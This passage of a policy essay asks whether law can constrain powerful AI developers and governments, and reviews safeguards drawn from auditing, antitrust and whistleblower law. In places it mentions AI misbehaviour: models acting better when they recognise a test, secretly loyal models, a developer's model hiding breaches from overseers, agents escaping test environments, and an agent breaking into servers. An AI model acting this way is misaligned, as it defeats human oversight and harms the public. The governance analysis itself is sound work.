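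The more serious worry, which 80,000 Hours describes, is that a developer with a monopoly on the best AI might "outgrow the world", becoming richer than everyone else combined. Suppose Northgate produced 1% of world output, and the ratio of its output to everyone else's rose by 50% a year. It would produce half of world output after about 11 years and 99% after about 23. If the ratio rose by only 10% a year, reaching half would take 48 years. A short monopoly would therefore be enough only if growth was extraordinarily fast. But 11 years is about half the time between the Sherman Act and the break-up of Standard Oil.

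### Reform takes years, and AI is speeding up

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, but it allows a rough comparison between the speed of AI progress and the speed of legal action. At the new pace, a three-year lawsuit, such as the states' case against Meta, would span as much progress as six years did at the old pace. If AI had improved at the new pace during the 21 years after the Sherman Act, the reformers would have faced the equivalent of 42 years of progress at the old pace.

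The law has sometimes acted quickly, though, when the rule and the body that applied it already existed. South Korea's Assembly ended martial law within about two and a half hours, Ukraine's parliament restored its anti-corruption agencies' independence in nine days, and Judge Lin temporarily blocked the president's ban on Anthropic after about four weeks, five months before her August ruling. Building new rules and institutions took much longer. Ukraine needed five years to open its special court, and the American railway commission waited 19 years for the power to set rates. Faster AI progress is therefore mainly a problem for countries that wait for a crisis before they write the rules.

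The United States may also be starting from a weaker position than before. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that for a century, new technologies overwhelmed the government's abilities, the government grew more complex in response, and changes in legal doctrine eventually made it accountable again. The Supreme Court and the president have now broken that pattern by dismantling agencies without any technological crisis to prompt it. They have changed doctrine, cut staff and made career officials easier to fire. If AI does cause a crisis, fewer experienced officials may be left to deal with it.

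### Needing workers and taxpayers

Even the strongest actors in the earlier cases needed large numbers of people. Governments still do, as taxpayers as well as soldiers. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, while corporate income tax brought in about a tenth.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, markets and culture serve people's interests partly because they cannot run without people, and that this dependence accounts for much of what people credit to elections and rights. AI could gradually remove that dependence, without a coup or any single decision to hand over power.

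Kulveit and colleagues describe a process driven by competition. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI will beat one that doesn't, and a country that holds back will worry about falling behind its rivals. They put labour's share of income at about 60%. As that share falls, workers have less to spend, pay less tax and have less leverage in a strike, so companies and the state have less reason to care what they want. Losses in one area make losses in others harder to resist, because whoever gains economically can also influence the news and the legislature. The law gives only limited protection, since the people who write and apply it face the same pressures, and AI may take over more of that work too.

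Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 in revenue from workers and 5 from Northgate. AI then halves what the workers pay, and the government makes up the difference by taxing Northgate. The workers now provide 40 and Northgate 45. A minister who once feared a general strike much more than a call from Northgate's president would now have reason to fear the call more.

*Position* (2026), a proposal for a tax on AI use, compares a government that can rely on AI to states that live on oil and need little from their citizens. It proposes passing the tax before governments lose the incentive to do so. It also says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, since both are fairly rich. They are better examples of citizens lacking political power, because neither country lets its people vote out their ruler.

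Political scientists disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. Michael Ross has found that it does, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is one. This fits the idea that institutions built before a windfall have a better chance of surviving it.

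Pensioners are another reason to doubt that people need to work to have political leverage. Most do no paid work, yet democratic governments court them because they vote. That leverage depends on honest elections, and it is less clear what would keep elections honest if a government had nothing to fear from strikes or from soldiers siding with protesters.

The change may also be less smooth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment might instead lead to riots, or to the election of a government that halts the process while it still can.

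Displacement of workers on this scale had not happened by May 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who noted that American unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, who is among those most worried about AI and power, told 80,000 Hours that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped advancing. She expects future systems to do nearly all economically valuable work, which would deprive people of the value of their labor, the one asset that everyone has and nobody can seize.

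### What outsiders can see

Standard Oil hid its railway discounts and Russia's bankers rigged their auctions, but outsiders could see the refineries and oil fields, and the losing bidders complained. An AI developer, by contrast, can use a model internally for months before outsiders hear of it. Universities are also less able to provide an independent view than they once were. According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022.

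Governments can be as secretive as companies. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who points out that governments buy surveillance tools from the companies they are supposed to regulate. Neither side then wants the public to know how the tools work, and laws on trade secrets and police investigations let both keep that information secret. The EU's AI Act does not cover AI used for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is public or private.

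Hadshar's main worry is that people will not unite against extreme concentration of power, though almost nobody wants it, because they will not understand what is happening. Events may move too fast, or the people gaining power may deliberately confuse them. In one of her scenarios, American elections continue, but small party groups rely on biased AI to choose the candidates. Voters pick whoever offers the best handouts and are happy enough because they are getting richer, while a handful of people decide on foreign policy and investment.

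Citizens would find it hard to organize against slanted AI advice because, on Weingast's account, they can act together only if they agree that someone has crossed a line. A thousand slightly slanted briefings would give them nothing as obvious to agree on as the soldiers at the National Assembly's windows in Seoul. But the scenario requires a lot of AI advice to lean the same way without a rival, a journalist or a disgruntled employee exposing it, which seems less likely while several companies compete to give that advice.

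### What a court can reach

An AI developer is in some ways easier for a court to reach than an oligarch who has moved his money abroad. The largest AI data centers draw about as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces, so a developer can't hide them or move them quickly, and a judge could order the utility to disconnect them. The chips go out of date within a few years, so a developer who defied a court would soon need to buy more, and only a few companies make them.

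A copied model is much harder to control. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, takes up one or two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium, with AI, which has no such physical bottleneck. A foreign government can match the best models within months. A court therefore probably couldn't stop someone from keeping a copy of a model, but it could probably stop them from running a million copies, which is what matters for constraining an AI workforce.

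Courts have less control over a defence ministry, which may own the data centre, guard it and classify its location. They may also hesitate to shut down a private data centre if hospitals depend on it.

Veitch thinks the law faces a more basic problem than enforcement. He describes a first stage, "venture legalism", in which companies use gaps in the law to build AI quickly and profitably, and a second, "algorithmic a-legality", in which AI systems act on their own in ways that the law can't classify as either legal or illegal. In his view, applying the law to these systems would have no effect, because they are not legal persons and penalties can't deter them. His most extreme example is a software agent on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company runs. Such an agent could hold its own money and pay for its own computing, which would make it difficult for any state to switch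 off.

But courts have long held owners responsible for their horses. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers, California sued OpenAI. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded, although the judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was permissible. Veitch's argument is much stronger for systems with no identifiable owner, though even those need electricity and chips that belong to someone.

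Veitch's other argument, that law often authorises arbitrary power as well as restraining it, is harder to dismiss. A husband in England could lawfully rape his wife until 1991, yet hardly anyone thought England lacked the rule of law. Veitch believes that law could not hold the owners of AI to account without abandoning basic parts of the capitalist economy, such as existing property rights. This probably goes too far, since the American government broke up Standard Oil and left the shareholders their property. But Rockefeller became richer as a result, which is awkward for the reformers.

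### The case that law will cope

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last is usually slow. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

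In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. AI agents have become far more capable since then, so the 3.5% figure is probably out of date. But the reasons for slow adoption may persist, especially where mistakes are dangerous. For example, one widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. If adoption takes decades, legislators and courts will have that time to adapt.

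Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. They think people can keep capable AI from gaining power by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, limits on access, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a threshold. They predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, Northgate could not get a legislature to give up its powers by persuasion alone.

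History also supports their argument. Companies in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation once competed by cutting corners on safety, and stopped when regulation made them bear the cost. Among four self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and then shut down. The sample is small, but the episode is recent and involves AI. In October 2026, Narayanan was still arguing on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) that past technological revolutions give people a road map for this one.

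Competition also helps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capabilities and was three points behind on another. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the leaders. A court or regulator could run one on its own machines to search a company's emails or check its safety reports, and the company could not alter the model or cut off access. The model would not need to be the best available to do this well. There is also much public opposition to draw on, as the votes against data centres showed.

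The optimistic case has two gaps that matter for legal constraint. *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly excludes military AI, so it gives little reassurance about a head of state or a general. It also relies on institutions that its authors consider weak. In a later essay, they say that decades of accumulated veto points and procedures have hobbled the American government, and that this is why emergency action by the president looks so tempting.

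### Where the two sides disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The disagreement is narrower on whether law can bind the people who control AI, and there is already some evidence on that question.

Much depends on whether AI can give someone power before the rest of society adopts it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that adoption will be slow or that progress has strict speed limits. Lawyers have been filing AI-written briefs with invented cases since 2023, so not all adopters are cautious. But even if adoption is slow, that may not protect the courts, because a developer can use its own AI to lobby, sue or do research without anyone else adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar point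 about criminals and other attackers, who can do harm without waiting for organisations to change. Courts and agencies change slowly, so slow adoption could put them further behind the companies they oversee.

They also disagree about whether anyone will get far ahead. The current race is close, at least between released models, but a lag of months matters more when progress speeds up. If models improve twice as fast, a developer six months behind is missing what used to be a year of progress. *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would gradually do more of the work of developing AI, with no sudden break. The speed-up at Anthropic does not refute this, though it suggests that gradual change may still be quite fast. *AI is not normal technology* argues that events have already falsified some of the first essay's claims.

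Governments have a mixed record against large technology companies. *Silicon Sovereigns* says corporate lawyers have "hopelessly outgunned" government lawyers in antitrust and intellectual property cases. The states' settlement with Meta is a substantial counterexample, but it took a very large coalition, so a state acting alone against a larger opponent should not expect the same result.

The two sides mostly agree that workers still have bargaining power and would lose much of it if AI could do nearly all their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into new work, much of it supervising AI, as they moved out of manual labour before. Hadshar expects that AI will be able to do the new work too. Employment figures will eventually show who is right, but by then workers may already have lost their bargaining power.

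### Conditions for legal constraint to survive

The earlier cases and the arguments about AI together suggest testable conditions that must continue to hold for law to keep working. The numbers in the table are rough judgements, and better data should replace them.

| Condition | How to test it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Courts and regulators can use AI nearly as good as the strongest actor's. | Give both the same legal and technical tasks, including unreleased models. | The gap grows two years running, or developers keep their best models private for longer. |
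| The government can do without any one supplier. | Switch a ministry to another model for a month. | Officials drop a penalty because they need the company's service. |
| Public revenue comes from many payers. | Add up what the largest AI companies pay. | One company pays more than a tenth, or its threat to leave stops a tax rise. |
| Outsiders can find serious breaches without the permission of whoever runs the system. | Count who first discovered each known incident. | Nearly all the reports come from the developer or ministry itself. |
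| Courts rule while the ruling still matters. | Compare the length of cases with how long a model stays in use. | Most rulings concern models that their developers have already withdrawn. |
| Someone independent can stop the machines. | Rehearse a shutdown with the utility and the cloud company. | Judges avoid shutdown orders because too much would fail, or the strongest systems move to sites no court can inspect. |
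| Using force still takes many people who could refuse. | Count how many would have to cooperate to close a parliament. | AI systems in the army or police answer to one office-holder. |
| Whoever is on top can lose. | Track changes of government and of the leading developer. | A government rewrites election rules in its own favour, or one developer keeps a large lead for several years. |
| The law also binds the government and its friends. | Compare how prosecutors treat its allies and its critics. | Charges disappear when an owner changes his politics. |

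The failure of any one condition would not be decisive. Norway has relied heavily on oil revenue for decades and kept its independent courts, probably because the other conditions held. A country that showed most of these signs and still enforced rulings against its most powerful people would be good evidence that the list is wrong.

In December 2026 the evidence is mixed. The leading developers are closely matched, and the Pentagon told Anthropic that it had plenty of other suppliers. Detection looks weaker, because Florida's suit against OpenAI relies heavily on the company's own disclosures, and METR needed Anthropic's permission to see its data. The Meta case suggests that products already change faster than courts can judge them. Nobody seems to have rehearsed a court-ordered shutdown of a large AI site, so whether one would work is mostly a guess.

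Several of these conditions could also fail together. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of good government assume the rulers and the ruled have roughly similar mental abilities. He imagines giving a superintelligent AI limited powers to govern and finds that this arrangement fails four of six requirements for good government, which include accountability and the ability to correct mistakes. He thinks better institutions could fix two of the failures by keeping the AI's role limited and the system resilient. But he sees no institutional remedy for the other two, which are that citizens could not follow the AI's reasons or effectively contest its actions.

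Rost's AI itself governs, but a person who controls an AI that nobody else can understand would raise much the same problem. Checks that used to be independent would all depend on the same ability to understand what the AI was doing. Suppose a regulator, a court and a newspaper each miss 30% of Northgate's serious breaches. If they work independently, a breach gets past all three less than 3% of the time. If all three use Northgate's own model to read the logs, and it hides the same breaches from each of them, a breach gets past all three 30% of the time.

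## Safeguards that AI governance could borrow

Adding another overseer won't help much if it also depends on Northgate's model. Someone has to be able to examine the company without needing its money, permission or technology, and pass the findings to people who can act on them. Legislators and regulators in other fields have tried several ways to arrange this. Most worked to some extent, though the people they restrained usually found ways to adapt.

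### Auditors the company neither picks nor pays

Independent audits protect the second link, detection. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their emissions. At first each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors often charged less than the measurements cost to take, so some presumably never took them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old system and put 233, chosen at random, under new rules:

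- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of about 24,000 under the old system.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

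Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better firms. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants were breaking the law on particulate emissions, but the standard audits caught only 7%.

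Pollution also fell at the plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest audits made a difference mainly where a serious penalty was likely to follow. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator responded with a closure warning or an order to cut off the power more than 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

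Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one mattered. That became a problem when the state adopted only some of them. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that has assigned auditors at random across Gujarat since 2015. But according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator had not introduced the repeat readings four years later. Regulators in the states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered a similar scheme but did not adopt it.

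Leaving out the repeat readings may undo much of the benefit. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $50 million from future AI audits and would lose all of it if anyone exposed a false report. With a 20% chance of a repeat test, Northgate would have to offer more than $10 million for a false report. With no repeat tests, almost any bribe would be enough. Northgate might well consider $10 million cheap, so a second team should probably repeat every important test for the largest developers.

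An AI law based on this approach would assign auditors at random, pay them from a levy on developers, and give them a legal right to see unreleased models. The companies that signed the White House Accord, by contrast, will hire their own auditors. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) calls for auditors to judge both whether a developer's safety policies are adequate and whether the developer follows them. Checking whether developers follow their policies is much closer to what the Gujarat auditors did. A second engineer can check a chimney reading by repeating it ten days later with the same instruments, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a safety policy is adequate.

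Assigning auditors by lottery also requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but only a few organisations can test the strongest AI models, so a lottery would keep selecting the same ones. The factories also knew in advance when auditors were coming and could run more cleanly that day. Similarly, a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Auditors of a defence ministry's systems would need security clearances, and they should report to the legislature as well as the minister.

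### Limits on holding several kinds of power

Even honest auditors can only check whether a company follows existing law, and a company with enough money and influence can change that law. One way to protect rule-making is to stop anyone from combining too many sources of influence.

By 2010 a few wealthy people controlled much of Israel's economy, mostly through pyramids, in which one company controls a second, which controls a third. Someone who owns 51% of the top company, which owns 51% of the next, which owns 51% of the one below, controls the bottom company with about 13% of its capital. After protests in 2011 over the cost of living, parliament passed a law in 2013 with three main parts:

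- It limited the number of layers in a pyramid.
- It banned any group from controlling both a large financial institution, with assets over 40 billion shekels (about $11 billion), and a large non-financial company, with sales or debts over 6 billion shekels.
- It made the government consider a group's power across the whole economy before selling it a state company or giving it rights to essential infrastructure.

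Ynetnews' *Israel passes law to break up big conglomerates* gives the example of Delek, an energy group that had to choose between its energy business and its insurer. Delek sold the insurer in 2019. By then, eight groups had sold either their financial or their non-financial businesses, according to *A Description and Analysis of the Implementation of the Concentration Law* (Botosh, 2020), a review for the Israeli parliament. The share of bank credit going to the 20 largest groups of borrowers fell from 54.6% in 2008 to 30.4% in 2017. The law can explain only part of that fall, because the figures start five years before it passed and other financial reforms were under way.

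Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh (2020), in *Regulatory Measures to Dismantle Pyramidal Business Groups*, found far fewer business groups in Israel in 2019 than in 2012. But some families rearranged their holdings to comply with the law while still controlling as many businesses as before. These findings concern ownership and don't show whether the families lost influence over legislators.

Hamdani and colleagues compare Israel with three other countries. The United States in the 1930s and Japan under American occupation dismantled their pyramids with rules that targeted them directly. South Korea relied mainly on better corporate governance after its crisis in the late 1990s, and its largest groups still dominate the economy. Hamdani and colleagues tentatively conclude that ordinary antitrust enforcement is unlikely to restrain groups that span many industries, though they studied only four countries.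 Israel is the most encouraging case for AI because it acted without a severe crisis.

Separation rules often move power instead of dispersing it. In the 1990s Israel stopped banks from controlling non-financial companies. The forced sales helped create the business groups that the 2013 law later broke up. As those groups shrank, pension funds and insurers gained influence, and their share of business lending rose from 18.4% in 2013 to 21.3% in 2019. In Japan, banks and other companies bought many of the shares that the old families had lost.

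Such rules also weaken over time. In 1933 Congress separated ordinary banking from most securities business. In 1998 the bank Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurance and securities group. Existing law required the new company to sell many of its businesses within a few years, but Congress removed the main barriers in 1999, so the company never had to sell them.

An AI version would first need a list of the kinds of power to keep apart. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) suggests five: economic, epistemic (power over knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. A legislature could use these to ban anyone from controlling both one of the strongest models and, say, a leading cloud provider or a major news outlet. Under such a ban, Google, which develops Gemini and runs one of the largest clouds, would have to split up. The equivalent for governments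 would be a rule that no official may direct the AI systems of the army, the police and the tax office at once.

Setting the threshold would be difficult. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that a few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. They would let an agency update such definitions. This would be quicker than passing a new law, but developers could lobby the agency.

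### Several enforcers who can act alone

A rule is also safer if more than one official can enforce it. This mainly protects the third link, because a case can still reach a judge if one enforcer loses interest or comes under pressure.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. It had its legal home in Delaware and its offices in California, so the attorneys general of both states could supervise it. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the charity's control over the business. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with both offices. In October they agreed not to oppose a new version, in which the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of the company. The main conditions were:

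- The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the company's mission and not its shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the foundation can require changes to a model or stop its release.
- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but not be a member of its board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

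OpenAI needed to win over both states, because either one could have sued. It was also in a hurry, because SoftBank, its main new investor, could have cut a $40 billion funding round to as little as $20 billion if the restructuring had not finished by the end of 2025.

The attorneys general had this leverage only because a former charity needed them not to object. Most AI developers were never charities and may never be in that position. The two states also negotiated the outcome privately, so no judge decided what OpenAI owed the public.

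A company can also try to escape a state's constraints by moving to another state. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the Ohio branch of Standard Oil out of the oil trust. Rockefeller and his partners eventually regrouped under a holding company in New Jersey, which had changed its law to allow this. In 2024 Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. California's attorney general, however, got OpenAI to commit to staying in the state.

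To create the same protection for AI in general, Congress could let states enforce a federal AI law without waiting for a federal agency. It would also have to be careful about overriding state laws. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress should override them only once it has decided on its own approach, because it passes so few laws (27 in 2023) that it would be unlikely to fill the gap or reverse a mistake. Having many enforcers exposes companies to conflicting orders, though a single federal court could help resolve them. States can also sue the federal government, so state enforcement is one of the few safeguards that could restrain a president as well as a company.

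### Insiders who can report

Employees are at a company every day, so they can see things that auditors and prosecutors don't. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about one in six, more than either auditors or the stock market regulator. In healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Most of the employees who were identified said they had lost their jobs or responsibilities as a result.

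The healthcare figures suggest that rewards help, though healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways. Employees of AI companies have unusually large sums to lose. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on whistleblowing in AI. It bans developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Winter and Bullock point out that this protection covers only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" those dangers. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal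 conduct. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report problems internally.

That leaves a gap for conduct that is dangerous but legal. Winter and Bullock note that it would probably have been legal to release, without warning, a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. SB 53 also defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If an engineer at Northgate discovered that a new model was secretly loyal to the company's president, it isn't clear that the law would protect her for reporting it.

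In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill with support from both parties. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Winter and Bullock were still urging Congress to pass it in April 2026. They compare it with a railway safety law that already protects people who report hazardous conditions. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, but it generally does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

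Officials have a harder time reporting wrongdoing than company staff do, because the evidence is often secret. American officials can take some complaints to inspectors general inside their departments, but President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. An AI law would need to let officials report to a body the president cannot dismiss, such as a congressional committee with cleared staff.

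This safeguard also depends on having insiders. If each person who knows about a breach has an independent one in five chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 89% with ten people but only 36% with two. A company or ministry that replaces its staff with AI will have fewer people who know its secrets.

### Access through several suppliers

The fourth link is better protected when a government can buy from several AI companies. The government can then more easily enforce the law against one of them, since its ministries can keep working if a court shuts down that company's systems.

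The US Air Force's use of two suppliers for fighter engines is a useful precedent. In the 1970s it relied on Pratt & Whitney for the engines of its F-15 and F-16 aircraft, and the engines were often unreliable. It paid General Electric to develop an alternative and split its orders between the two companies from 1984. Pratt & Whitney offered better terms once it had a rival. But keeping a second supplier is expensive. The government had spent about $3 billion on an alternative engine for the F-35 when the Pentagon cancelled it in 2011.

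In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. When it later fell out with Anthropic, it could turn to other companies, so Anthropic's refusal was less of an obstacle to domestic surveillance. A government with several suppliers can look for the least scrupulous one, much as Gujarat's factories could look for a lenient auditor. Requiring every supplier to provide law-following AI would reduce this problem.

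Forethought recommends several suppliers for military AI for another reason, to make coups harder. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any given company has built a secret loyalty into its systems. If one company supplies the whole army, there is a 5% chance that all of the army's AI is compromised. With three independent suppliers, the chance that all of it is compromised falls to one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one supplier's systems are compromised rises to about 14%. Since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, even a third of the army's AI could be too much for any one supplier to provide. Forethought also wants a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

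None of this helps with a model that a developer keeps for itself. Forethought therefore wants developers to share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties. In August 2026, after several developers disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called for more visibility into how companies use AI internally. He also wanted mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate, because voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". A law could require Northgate to give a public testing institute and the legislature's technical staff access to each new model as soon as its employees start relying on it.

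### Restraints that companies put on themselves

Some AI companies have set up bodies that can overrule their own managers. The best-known test came in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to resign, and Microsoft, the main investor, had offered to hire them. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but the employees and Microsoft had more power in practice.

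The conditions from 2025 give OpenAI's foundation a firmer legal position. But when the restructuring took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly have been supervising themselves. OpenAI agreed that within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board. The foundation's directors could still choose not to use their powers, and the attorneys general could do little about it unless OpenAI broke its commitments.

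The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. The stock market listing in November 2026 brought in shareholders who may care mainly about the share price, and their power to change the trust depends on the voting rights of their shares. Even if they leave the trust unchanged, a falling share price would put pressure on the directors it elects.

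Anthropic's trustees are more detached from the business than most of OpenAI's foundation directors were in 2025. But two public officials can hold OpenAI to its conditions, while Anthropic left enforcement of its trust to the company itself and to long-standing groups of shareholders. Neither arrangement would stop a government from taking over a company or ordering it to change its models. Self-restraint still helps, since a board that wants to obey the law makes enforcement easier. However, it is the weakest of these safeguards because the people it restrains can usually undo it.

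### Agencies that neither side can capture

Most of the stronger safeguards need a capable public agency, and a president could turn such an agency against his opponents. Bagg sees this as the same danger as capture by private wealth. He argues that people should design agencies to resist both, and he draws on several ideas for doing it:

- Simple structural rules, such as a ban on combining two kinds of business, leave an industry less technical detail to exploit.
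- "Regulatory contrarians" are officials whose job is to challenge an agency from within or nearby. The American tax service has one, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who reports its failings to Congress.
- Citizens chosen by lot can oversee officials. A company can't cultivate them in advance because it doesn't know who they will be, which is also an advantage of assigning auditors at random.

Bagg is more doubtful about referendums and public comments on proposed rules, though both sound democratic. He notes that elites often find referendums easier to manipulate than parliamentary procedures, and that industry frequently dominates the comments. There is little evidence yet on how well citizens chosen by lot would oversee an AI agency. They would probably be better at judging whether officials had dropped a case for a bad reason than whether a model was safe. Ukraine's use of foreign experts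 to screen judges is another way to involve people whom local interests cannot easily influence.

Winter and Bullock are more concerned with timing. They propose what they call radical optionality, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on being able to regulate well later. They argue that nobody knows which rules transformative AI will need, and that the institutions to apply them take years to build. They would start with reporting duties, testing, whistleblower protection, better security and much more hiring. These measures would cost companies little. For example, one abandoned American proposal would have required about five developers to email the government every few months.

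They leave out broader emergency powers, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a reason. They think powers to gather information are much harder to abuse. That is probably true of testing, but less true of reporting. A president who wants to prosecute only his critics needs to know which developers have broken which rules, and he could learn this from mandatory reports. If a legislative committee with opposition members received the same reports, it could at least see which violators he had chosen not to prosecute.

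Radical optionality also assumes that a government will still be able to act when it wants to. Developers that grow rich under light rules can use the money to oppose stricter ones, as the winners from partial reform in post-communist countries opposed further reform. Winter and Bullock's "if-then" rules are a partial answer. A legislature passes the rule now, but it takes effect only when a specified condition is met, so a company that opposes the rule at that point has to get it repealed, which is harder than stopping it from passing.

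Someone still has to decide whether the condition has been met. In one example from LawAI, an export rule for risky models would take effect once an AI system could check whether a model was covered, for no more than $10,000 and with error rates of 1% or less. The US commerce secretary would decide when such a system existed. LawAI acknowledges that an administration opposed to regulation could delay that decision for a long time. A court or an independent panel might be a better choice.

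### Sharing without theft or collusion

Dispersing access can make a model less secure. If each site that holds a copy has a 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one of ten sites does is 18%. Outsiders can avoid most of this risk by using the model on the developer's machines instead of holding a copy. But then Northgate could watch the tests or quietly substitute a safer model. A reasonable compromise might be to keep two or three copies in highly secure public facilities, with at least one under the legislature's control. Winter and Bullock also suggest making good security a condition of government contracts.

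An agreement among the leading developers to delay dangerous models could also conflict with antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they sell. American courts have been wary of accepting safety as a justification for such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

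There is good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the technology. The case settled without a trial. AI developers could similarly agree on a weak safety standard and then all point to it as normal practice.

Winter and Bullock propose official guidance or legal protection for sharing specified kinds of safety information. One model is a 2014 statement by the two federal antitrust agencies that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Sharing the results of failed safety tests should be similarly easy to allow. An agreement on release dates is much riskier because it directly limits what customers can buy.

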